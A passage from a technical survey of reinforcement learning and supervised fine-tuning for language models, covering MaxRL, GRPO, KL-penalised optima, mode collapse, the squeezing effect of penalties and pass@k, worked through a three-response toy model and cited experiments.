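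Other results are less clear-cut. In early runs, *ANCORA* (2026) found no large or consistent difference between MaxRL's division by the mean and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, although the runs weren't a controlled comparison. Decugis and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. They found that concentrating on hard prompts made each update more informative but also noisier. This suited the early, exploratory part of training, while concentrating on medium-difficulty prompts suited the later part, so no fixed weight was best throughout.

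MaxRL also gives the hardest prompts much less than the full likelihood weight. With 16 samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets about 15% of that weight, while one with a pass rate of 0.30 gets more than 99%. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same total number of samples as MaxRL but redistributes them among the prompts to even out these shares. This improved coverage over MaxRL in mazes and mathematics.

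The theoretical case for log P is weaker than the name "maximum likelihood" suggests. *CurveRL* (2026) describes the use of log P in RL as heuristic. Davis and Recht argue that log P can naturally be interpreted as maximum likelihood only if each prompt has a single correct answer. A flexible enough model reaches the same optimum whether it is trained on log P, GRPO's objective, or the plain pass rate, so the weighting matters mainly when training stops early or prompts compete for a model's limited capacity.

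### Two different probabilities

The p in SFT is the probability of one exact token or text, while the P in MaxRL is the probability of any correct answer, which can be much higher. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time, in a thousand equally likely ways. Each solution then has a probability of 0.0009. If one of them is the demonstration, its inverse-probability weight is about 1,100, but the weight for the problem's pass rate is only 1.1. The demonstration's probability is low because there are many good ways to write a solution, and the model has little left to learn about the problem. A low pass rate would mean that the model usually fails.

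The weights also have different effects within a single prompt. In the toy case, the full likelihood weight makes the ordinary RL step larger without changing its direction, so B's logit still rises 29 times as much as C's. The weight therefore gives hard prompts larger updates but doesn't favor rare answers within a prompt. SFT on C raises C's logit and lowers B's. MaxRL reinforces only responses that a checker has approved, while SFT may push hardest toward a demonstrator's mistakes or quirks.

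Giving less weight to rare tokens in SFT is therefore consistent with giving more weight to hard prompts in RL. If only one output is correct, though, p and P are the same, and the evidence favors keeping the factor when that probability starts near zero. REINFORCE on ImageNet and the −p loss on the character puzzles both maximise the average probability of the right output. Both failed when that probability started low, while maximising its logarithm worked. The distinction between p and P doesn't explain why rare tokens hurt in mathematics, where noisy demonstrations and a lack of consistency in the original model remain plausible causes.

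SFT can also favor hard prompts. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* does this by subtracting the model's pass rate on a prompt from the weight of its demonstration. It measures the pass rate with two responses per prompt, so a demonstration gets full weight if both are wrong, half if one is right, and none if both are right. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, plain SFT lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 56.4% to 52.2%, while the weighted version raised it to 57.4%. Most of the weighted version's advantage over plain SFT therefore came from avoiding this loss. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 24.2% with either method.

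## Which method puts all the probability on one answer?

When people say a training method "seeks the argmax", they could mean the most probable response or the one with the highest reward. In the toy model, A is the most probable response, while B and C share the highest reward. SFT on C makes C the most probable response, regardless of its reward. RL moves probability towards the responses with the highest reward, even if they were improbable at the start.

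At its optimum, SFT on C gives probabilities of 0, 0 and 1 to A, B and C, even though B is also correct.

The average reward in the toy case is the probability of B plus the probability of C. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever A has probability 0, so putting all the probability on B, putting it all on C and splitting it evenly between them are all optimal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy. With rewards of 0 and 1, every distribution that contains only correct responses has the same average reward. If C's reward were 1.1 and B's were still 1, the only optimal distribution would put all the probability on C.

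In theory, SFT with one demonstration has to put all the probability on a single answer to reach its optimum, while RL with tied rewards doesn't have to. Yet researchers mostly complain about lost variety, or mode collapse, after RL. This is partly because of how the probabilities change from one update to the next.

### How a tie between correct answers breaks

The policy gradient raises B's logit faster than C's, because the two have the same advantage and B is more probable, so B's lead grows. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, write this for very small, exact steps as

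d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the advantage. Following the equation from the toy model's starting point gives these probabilities:

| Pass rate | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.0100 | 29 to 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.0112 | 44 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.893 | 0.0069 | 129 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.988 | 0.0023 | 426 to 1 |
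| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.0007 | about 1,350 to 1 |

C's probability rises slightly while A is losing most of its probability, then falls to less than a tenth of its starting value. C's logit never goes down, but its probability falls because B's logit rises faster. GRPO with very large groups would follow the same path at a different speed, but filtered SFT on one batch of data ends with the ratio back at 29 to 1.

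Sinha, Elango and Liu overstate what their equation gives for tied rewards when they call the collapse inevitable and describe the growth of the lead as exponential. B and C share an advantage equal to the remaining error rate, which shrinks towards zero as training succeeds. In the toy case, the lead eventually doubles only when the error rate falls by a factor of four, so C still has some probability if the developer stops at a pass rate of 0.99. A lead is also not always permanent. If C scored 1.1, B would still pull ahead at first, but once A had nearly gone, the average reward would exceed 1 and B's advantage would turn negative. Exact updates would then move probability back to C, although very slowly.

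A small experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows the effect with sampled updates. An agent moves across a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards. There are 35 paths to one endpoint and 7 to the other, so a random walker reaches the first more often. An agent trained with GRPO reached both endpoints early in training but ended up choosing the 35-path endpoint nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus throughout. Lack of exploration can't explain this, since the agent had already visited the endpoint it later abandoned.

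### The optimum with a KL penalty

The usual defence is to subtract β times the KL divergence from the reference model, π_ref. The objective becomes

J_β = Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since R equals β log exp(R/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J_β = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The quantity π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into one:

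π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then

J_β = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal distribution.

With β = 0.5, the factor exp(R/β) is 1 for A and e² ≈ 7.39 for B and C. Multiplying each response's original probability by its factor gives 0.70 for A, 2.143 for B and 0.074 for C. Dividing these products by their sum gives the third row below.

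| β | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.520 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.735 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.952 | 0.033 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0.967 | 0.033 |

B is 29 times as likely as C in every row, because equal rewards multiply both by the same factor. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that weakening the penalty therefore never makes a rare correct response more likely relative to a common one. The penalty preserves the reference model's balance between them, so if that model almost always used one method, the optimum will too.

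The last row is the reference model with its wrong responses filtered out. Dymetman proves that the optimum approaches this filtered model as β goes to 0, and that no other fully correct distribution is as close to the reference model in KL divergence. Even a tiny KL penalty therefore favours the filtered model over every other fully correct distribution, but when β is exactly 0 there is no penalty and they all tie again.

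The value of β is hard to interpret by itself, since the pass rate at the optimum also depends on the starting model. Dymetman calculates that reaching a pass rate of 0.9 takes a β of 0.23 for a model that starts at 0.1 and 0.45 for one that starts at 0.5. The toy model would need a β of about 0.33. Developers who copy a β from one model to another may therefore get quite different results.

Unequal rewards can overturn the reference model's balance. For any two responses, the formula gives

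π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β]

GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equally likely responses about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If C scored 1.1 in the toy case, it would become more probable than B at any β below about 0.03. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so with a weak penalty the optimum has almost no variety.

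### Prior, evidence and an objection

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, and three researchers argued in 2022 for reading it as Bayesian inference. In this reading, the reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. At β = 0.5, the evidence favours a correct response over a wrong one by 7.39 to 1. The prior odds of a correct response are 0.30 to 0.70, so the posterior odds are about 3.2 to 1 and the pass rate is 0.76.

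On this view, the penalty is part of the goal because a language model should represent a range of texts. Maximising reward alone would be the wrong aim even if the reward were perfect. In an experiment they cite, training gave a reward of 1 to any text containing the word "Paris". Countless sentences with a single mention would have earned the full reward, but the model ended up with very little variety and mentioned Paris as often as it could.

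When the argument appeared on an AI alignment forum, one commenter objected that developers should often want a model with no randomness, because the best available output is better than a random choice among several. If developers want variety, such as ten different attempts at a problem, the commenter thought the reward should measure how varied the attempts are. Staying close to the distribution of web text seemed to this commenter like a shortcut. Another commenter replied that human feedback may never be reliable enough to optimise without restraint, and that staying close to existing text limits how far a model can exploit errors in the feedback.

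The toy case supports the objection as it applies to variety, because the penalty preserves the reference model's 29 to 1 ratio, which may be unrelated to how much variety a user needs. The argument that the penalty protects against a flawed reward doesn't depend on variety.

### Covering a target or settling on part of it

SFT minimises the forward KL from the demonstrations to the model. RL with a penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), a reverse KL, as the rewritten objective shows. (This is separate from the penalty itself, which compares the model with the reference model. π* is the target that the reward and the penalty define together.)

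In the standard account, which Lambert gives, the forward KL heavily penalises a model for missing any part of the target, which pushes it to cover the whole target. Under the reverse KL, the model can concentrate on one part of the target with little penalty for missing the rest.

That choice arises only when the model can't match the target. Dymetman gives a small example. Each response is three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible responses are correct, and the starting model's pass rate is about 0.35. The model in training generates each digit based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first digit when it generates the third.

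When Dymetman fitted this limited model to the filtered model by forward KL, the limited model spread its probability widely and its pass rate was only 0.39. RL with a KL penalty made the responses correct much more often but much less varied. At β = 0.2, 97% of the probability was on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous digit, and at β = 0.1, 97% was on 000 alone.

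Dymetman predicts, but does not prove, that something similar happens in large language models. A model can easily memorise one correct text, but to reproduce all correct texts in the right proportions, it must coordinate its choices at every branch point. For some checkers, no standard language model can do this exactly. In the same small case, even a model that could represent the target collapsed when β was very low. Starting from a solution found with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so here the path of training caused it.

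GX-Chen and colleagues question the standard account. If a model is flexible enough to match its target, both directions of KL have the same optimum, so the target alone determines how much variety remains. The toy model is flexible enough, so SFT on a large sample from π* at β = 0.5 would end at 0.240, 0.735 and 0.025, the same probabilities that RL with the penalty reaches. SFT on C alone also minimises a forward KL, but it puts all the probability on C because the target contains only C.

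Reversing the penalty doesn't solve the problem either. With KL(π_ref ‖ π) as the penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the toy case at β = 0.5 this gives 0.289, 0.687 and 0.024, again with B at 29 times C. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a suitable rescaling of the rewards gives the two penalties the same optimum.

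To test the theory, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each, under a range of penalty strengths. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The theory explains why 2 never caught up, but not fully why it disappeared, because the optimum keeps the original ratio between the two. The widening lead that Sinha and colleagues describe could explain the rest.

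In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) still attribute mode collapse to the reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, assigns each response in a sampled group a target share of the probability that rises with its reward, and adds a loss for missing those shares. They tested it on optimisation puzzles with many valid solutions but few good ones, such as finding short routes. DMPO's solutions scored 43.9% on a measure of quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and it also gained 2% on mathematics. These results don't show which direction of KL causes the collapse, because DMPO changes the target as well as the divergence. It gives two responses with equal rewards equal shares, however improbable one of them was in the reference model. The added loss is also a squared error, which the paper uses as a more stable stand-in for the forward KL.

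Other experiments on the choice of divergence have given conflicting results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse KL, and Dymetman reports that in their work the forward KL and a symmetrical relative of it improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Kruszewski, Dymetman and colleagues aimed directly at the filtered model with a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Moving towards the forward end increased variety but reduced precision. In contrast, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematics on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests that the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful.

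These results are consistent with each other if real models are more flexible than Dymetman's three-digit model but less flexible than the toy one. The target distribution determines how varied a model's responses would be if it matched the target exactly, and the divergence affects what is lost when it doesn't.

### Changing the target

Several recent methods change what the optimum looks like. They differ in how they treat C.

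*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a side effect of the ordinary penalty, which leaves some probability on wrong answers (24% in the toy case at β = 0.5). The paper's method, CoKL, compares the new model with the reference model after removing the wrong responses from both. Probability can then move from A to the correct responses, B and C, without penalty, as long as the ratio of B to C stays the same.

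GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of rare good responses. Their method, MARA, picks the good response z that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every other good response y the reward

R(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The second term exactly offsets the differences in the reference model's probabilities. In the toy case, the term for C is 0.5 × log 29, or about 1.68. Adding it raises C's reward from 1 to 2.68 and makes B and C equally likely at the optimum.

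Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of its outcome, which they estimate from how often the outcome appears in the group. This is the inverse-probability weight again. It cancels the factor of p in the policy gradient, and the expected change in a logit becomes proportional to

Rᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ

In the toy case, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1, this step is exactly twice the SFT step on a dataset that is half B and half C. Both methods have the same optimum, in which each response's probability equals its share of the total reward.

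| Objective | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.735 | 0.025 |
| CoKL, any β above 0 | 0 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| MARA, β = 0.5 | 0.140 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Rewards divided by probability, no penalty | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs ended with a nearly even split and still got the format right. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative requests and tested it with a separate reward model. It gave an average of 3.88 distinct kinds of response after RLOO and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the direction of the penalty. The test reward was also higher after MARA, at 1.45 or 1.60 compared with 1.28 after RLOO. A measure of variety in meaning didn't improve, at 0.192 for RLOO and 0.186 or 0.193 for MARA.

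Dividing by probability gave the largest gains, on tasks that suit it. HypoSpace is a set of puzzles with a known, finite list of valid solutions, such as all the three-dimensional structures consistent with a view from above. Sinha and colleagues measured what fraction of the solutions a trained model could find:

| Task | GRPO | Rewards divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
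| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

On causal graphs, the result depended heavily on how well the frequencies in each group of samples estimated the probabilities. With only four samples per group, the method found 17.6% of the solutions, barely more than GRPO.

For open-ended text, someone also has to decide what counts as a different answer. Two responses can give the same proof in different words, so a method that equalises the probabilities of whole texts may mostly produce more paraphrases. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem in their puzzles by counting final outcomes, but in the grid experiment the model still collapsed onto a few paths to each outcome.

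### Variety in trained models

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, counted the distinct solutions that models produced to competition mathematics problems. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, they compared a pretrained model with versions trained with RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL. They sampled 256 responses to each problem in three problem sets, grouped responses whose wording overlapped closely, and counted the correct and incorrect groups separately.

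RL sharply reduced the number of incorrect groups, whether it started from the pretrained model or the SFT model. It also reduced the number of correct groups. SFT added correct groups and kept the incorrect ones. The 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern on the HumanEval programming problems.

The fall in incorrect groups is partly automatic, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to group. The fall in correct groups is more informative, because RL produces more correct responses and so more chances to find different ones. Matsutani and colleagues found a similar contrast when they grouped sentences instead of whole responses. RL concentrated the reasoning on a small set of common steps, while SFT spread it over many.

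The SFT models had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so their new solutions may be R1's. SFT on one person's solutions, or on the model's own, might add far fewer new solutions. The comparison also used public models that different teams had trained on different data. Matsutani and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which means they divided every logit by 0.6 before applying the softmax. In the toy case, that alone would turn a ratio of 29 to 1 into about 274 to 1, so some solutions that seem to have vanished may only have become too rare to appear in 256 samples.

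Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, not how many correct methods a model uses. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL-trained models beat their starting models when each gets one attempt, but that the starting models overtake them as the number of attempts grows. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe this pattern as frequent. Matsutani and colleagues attribute it to RL-trained models having fewer correct solution paths, but on any single problem pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. If the toy model moved all of C's probability to B, it would lose a correct method, but its pass@k would stay the same.

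Pass@k can fall only if the pass rate falls on some problems. If the pass rate on a hard problem drops from 0.02 to 0.001, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts drops from 99% to 23%, while pass@1 barely changes. Losing solution methods could cause such drops indirectly. A method that the model stops using during RL because another works just as well on the training problems may be the only one that works on a harder test problem.

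Prolonged SFT on final answers also reduced pass@k, so the loss isn't unique to RL. MaxRL usually raised pass@k above the starting model's, which counts against the claim that RL with checked answers always narrows what a model can solve. It doesn't contradict the finding that ordinary GRPO often does.

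## Where does the probability go when a response is penalised?

RL with a baseline gives every below-average response a negative advantage, so training pushes that response's logit down. Researchers call this downward push a negative gradient, and some blame it for part of the loss of variety during RL. SFT has no negative weights, so it can lower a response's probability only by raising that of others. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses gain whatever a penalised response loses. The softmax function, rather than the penalty itself, determines which ones gain.

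### Two penalties in the toy case

A penalty on a response is an SFT step with the signs reversed. It lowers the penalised response's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that response's probability, so the most likely alternative's logit rises the most. If only the penalised logit moved, the probabilities of all the other responses would grow by the same factor and keep their ratios. Because the other logits also rise by different amounts, the most likely alternative's probability grows by the largest factor.

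Suppose a faulty checker rejects C, the rare correct answer. One step of size 1 changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.70, +0.29 and −0.99, and their probabilities become 0.783, 0.215 and 0.002. C loses only 0.008 because its probability was already low. A, the wrong answer, gains 0.083, nearly all of it from B, which is correct and was not penalised. The pass rate falls from 0.30 to 0.22.

Penalising A instead changes the logits by −0.30, +0.29 and +0.01. The probabilities become 0.566, 0.423 and 0.011, so both correct answers become more likely and the pass rate rises to 0.43.

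When the step is small, another response gains probability only if its probability plus the penalised response's probability is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two samples from the model are identical. That chance is 0.574 here. If C is penalised, the probabilities of B and C add up to 0.30, so B loses probability. If A is penalised, even C gains, because the probabilities of A and C add up to 0.71.

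Repeating the penalties changes the picture:

| Penalties so far | A, if C is penalised | B | C | A, if A is penalised | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.215 | 0.002 | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.930 | 0.070 | 0.0001 | 0.136 | 0.856 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.012 | below 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.994 | 0.0015 |

Five penalties on a response that started at 1% nearly eliminate B. Five penalties on A fix the error, but they leave C with less than a sixth of its original probability, because A was already rare by the fourth step. The push in SFT fades as the demonstration becomes likely, but the push of a penalty, 1 − p, grows towards its maximum as the response disappears. In RL, the penalties stop once the model no longer produces A, because there are no more samples of A to penalise. Training on a fixed dataset can keep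 penalising A after that point.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call this movement of probability towards the most likely option the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a softmax classifier where training changes only the last layer, a penalty of any size makes the penalised option less likely and the most likely of the other options more likely. No other logit rises more than the logit of this most likely alternative, so its share of the total probability must grow.

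According to their summary, most of the lost probability goes to that one option, though this is a trend and not part of the proof. Likely options tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the penalised option is rarer.

In a simulation with 50 options, where the probability went depended heavily on the starting probabilities. When all the options were nearly equally likely, penalising one spread its lost probability evenly over the rest. When a handful of options held most of the probability, penalising the likeliest raised the others in that handful and left the rest almost unchanged. But penalising an option with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ sharply raised the top option and lowered every other option, including some that had been fairly likely.

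### How preference training exposed it

Several groups first noticed the problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Both responses often became less likely during training.

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on the two datasets and model families from their SFT experiments. Every type of response they tracked eventually lost probability. To find out where it had gone, they took the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in a preferred response and added these up. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a bigger rise than SFT had produced for its own demonstrations. The model had come to assign much more probability to its most likely tokens, whether or not they made a good answer.

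They also tested the explanation by changing the starting point. Before DPO, they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the later penalties would fall on likely text, as in the second toy case rather than the first. This copy was slightly worse before DPO, winning about 47% of comparisons with a copy fine-tuned only on the preferred responses. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude.

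In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred response. They found that it can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

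Razin and colleagues trace the drop in the probability of "No" to parameters it shares with "Never". When the model represents the two answers by similar vectors, lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. Squeezing alone can't explain the result. With one-token answers to the same prompt, the upward and downward pushes on all the other logits cancel, so "No" would have to gain probability if each logit could move independently. Removing the most similar pairs from the refusal data prevented the damage, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

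### Does it happen in reinforcement learning?

Similarly, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO often makes correct answers less likely, or only slightly more likely, and attributes this to the penalties on wrong answers. For models that use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives that the effect is worse when the model gives the wrong responses a low probability, as in the first toy case, or represents them much like the correct ones, as in likelihood displacement. Ren proposes a way to find the tokens in a wrong response that training should not penalise, which improved average mathematics scores on several Qwen2.5 models.

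Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, extend the squeezing argument from single tokens to whole responses. They argue that penalising improbable responses moves probability to the response the model would produce by always choosing its most probable token. This is plausible, because squeezing at each position favours the most probable token there, but their proof doesn't establish it. The proof lowers the penalised response's score and leaves all the other scores unchanged. In the toy case, that would give probabilities of 0.704, 0.292 and 0.004, with A and B both rising by the same factor, but a sign error in the proof turns this rise into a fall.

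Their remedy alternates GRPO with short phases of likelihood training on the model's own less probable samples, including incorrect ones. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on up to 10,000 problems and measured pass@128 on five competition sets. The averages over the five sets are:

| Training problems | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, SPS | 7B, GRPO | 7B, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.7% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
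| 5,000 | 36.0% | 45.3% | 50.7% | 48.7% |
| 10,000 | 37.3% | 45.3% | 47.3% | 51.3% |

The gains are clear for the small model but mixed for the larger one. With 5,000 problems, the larger model's average pass@1 fell from 8.7% to 5.6%. The mechanism is uncertain because the extra phases used only four steps at a thousandth of the RL learning rate.

Huo and colleagues also measured the log-probability of the responses that models produce by always choosing the most likely token. GRPO raised it by about 2 on the 2024 AIME and 6 on the 2025 AIME. SPS kept it at the original level on the 2024 set but raised it to exactly the same value as GRPO on the 2025 set. Ren and Sutherland saw a much larger rise of 50 with DPO, though the comparison is rough because the models and texts differ. GRPO also raised pass@128 well above the starting level in the larger model, so any squeezing there didn't prevent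 a gain in coverage.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, change only the penalties. When a response is wrong, their method (APO) pushes its tokens down as usual. At each position it also pulls up the combined probability of the eight tokens that the reference model rated highest, leaving out the penalised one. Updates on correct responses stay as they were. The table gives average pass@1, then average pass@k, on five sets of mathematics problems, with k at 256 for three sets and 16 for two:

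| Model | Before RL | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 / 71.9 | 42.7 / 70.6 | 37.8 / 72.9 | 43.6 / 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.7 / 77.0 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 50.7 / 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.8 / 55.1 | 25.1 / 43.8 | 22.0 / 47.0 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

On the two Qwen models, GRPO had reduced coverage only slightly, and APO more than made up the loss. On Llama, GRPO reduced coverage by 11 points, and APO recovered about 3 of them. The upward pull seems to contribute, since removing it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 from 50.7% to 48.9%.

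However, the pull on each token is proportional to the token's current probability. If A were penalised in the toy case, the pull would raise B's logit 29 times as much as C's. The pull keeps probability within a set of plausible tokens but does little to raise a token whose probability is already near zero, which may be why so much of Llama's loss remained.

Other methods weaken the penalty on responses that are already rare. *ReCo* (2026) multiplies each token's update by p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for A and 0.0099 for C. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to DPO for models that handle images and got better captions than with ordinary DPO.

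### Training on penalties alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that training a model only with penalties did not ruin it, which is evidence that penalties are not mainly destructive. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with eight samples per problem. One version learned only from its correct responses, and another only from penalties on its incorrect ones.

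| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of full weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on penalties alone gave almost all of GRPO's gain in accuracy on MATH without lowering pass@256. It also kept the entropy of the model's predictions close to its original level, while training on correct responses alone quickly reduced it. When Wang, Li and colleagues later ran penalty-only training on the same model with different data, it matched GRPO's pass@1 and beat its pass@k by less than a point, so the advantage in variety may be modest.

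Both teams start from the same formula, in which penalising a response raises the probability of each alternative in proportion to its current probability. Zhu, Xia and colleagues see this as a strength because the model falls back on alternatives that were already likely, while Wang, Li and colleagues see it as the cause of collapse.

Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones have the same effect when training averages over all possible samples. The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so training to lower one is the same as training to raise the other. In the toy case, reward-only and penalty-only training give the same average step as ordinary RL, so B's lead over C would grow equally under either. The different results must come from the ways real training departs from that average, such as using small samples and taking several steps on each batch.

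Small samples probably matter a good deal. Rewarding a draw of B lowers C's logit by 0.01, while penalising a draw of A raises it by 0.01. Under reward-only training, C gains only in the rare groups that contain it, and bad luck can remove it for good. Once nearly all responses are correct, reward-only training also goes on reinforcing whichever correct response it happens to draw, so chance differences build up. Penalty-only training stops, because it has no mistakes left to work on. (Whether penalties also help a model to keep its other abilities is a question for a later section.)

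The two toy penalties suggest that squeezing will be strongest when the rejected responses come from a fixed dataset or another model, as they did in Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs. Training on samples from the current model penalises A seventy times as often as C, and penalising common mistakes spreads probability to the alternatives. If every sampled response received the same penalty, the average push on every logit would be zero.

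The effect of penalising rare tokens doesn't disappear entirely in RL. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that low-probability tokens contribute disproportionately large gradients in GRPO, and that penalised samples strongly influence the direction of the update. With few samples per prompt, nothing may offset a penalty on one rare token.

Penalties also help only if a good response gains much of the probability they remove. If B were wrong too, penalising A would move 0.133 of probability to B and only 0.001 to C. Training would then have to penalise B as well, and by that point C might be even rarer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues therefore recommend weighting penalties heavily for models that are already strong in the subject, such as the Qwen models they tested.

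The effect of a penalty also depends on which wrong answers are penalised. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors, and trains a separate model to write plausible but wrong reasoning. But near misses are also the most likely to resemble correct responses, so penalising them can lower the probability of the correct responses too.

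## Can reinforcement learning raise a response the model almost never gives?

In the toy case, an average RL step barely raises C's logit, and a rarer response would gain even less. The gain is small because the samples may not contain the response, and because the samples for a prompt may all earn the same reward.

### Missing samples and silent groups

If a response has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 50% chance of seeing it requires 69 samples if p is 0.01 and about 6,900 if p is 0.0001. The GRPO runs described so far mostly drew 8 or 16 samples per prompt. Until a response appears in a batch, its probability changes only as a side effect of updates on other text.

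Bay and Yearick call a group of samples silent if all its rewards are equal. Every advantage is then zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. With pass rate P and group size G, this happens with probability

Pᴳ + (1 − P)ᴳ

In the toy case, only about 6% of groups of eight responses provide no training signal, but 92% don't contain C. Training makes good progress on the problem, mostly by making B more likely. If B were wrong too, 92% of the groups would provide no training signal.

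*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) deliberately trained on 190 MATH problems, for each of which 512 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were either all correct or all wrong. The advantages vanished, and most of the remaining update came from the KL penalty.

DAPO discards silent groups and samples extra prompts to replace them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that DAPO still has to generate full responses to the prompts it discards, and proposes predicting each prompt's difficulty beforehand. Both methods direct training towards prompts the model sometimes solves, but neither helps with prompts it never solves.

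### Why the gradient vanishes

Better sampling would not remove the whole problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the expected gradient, which is the average over every possible response. For a single prompt,

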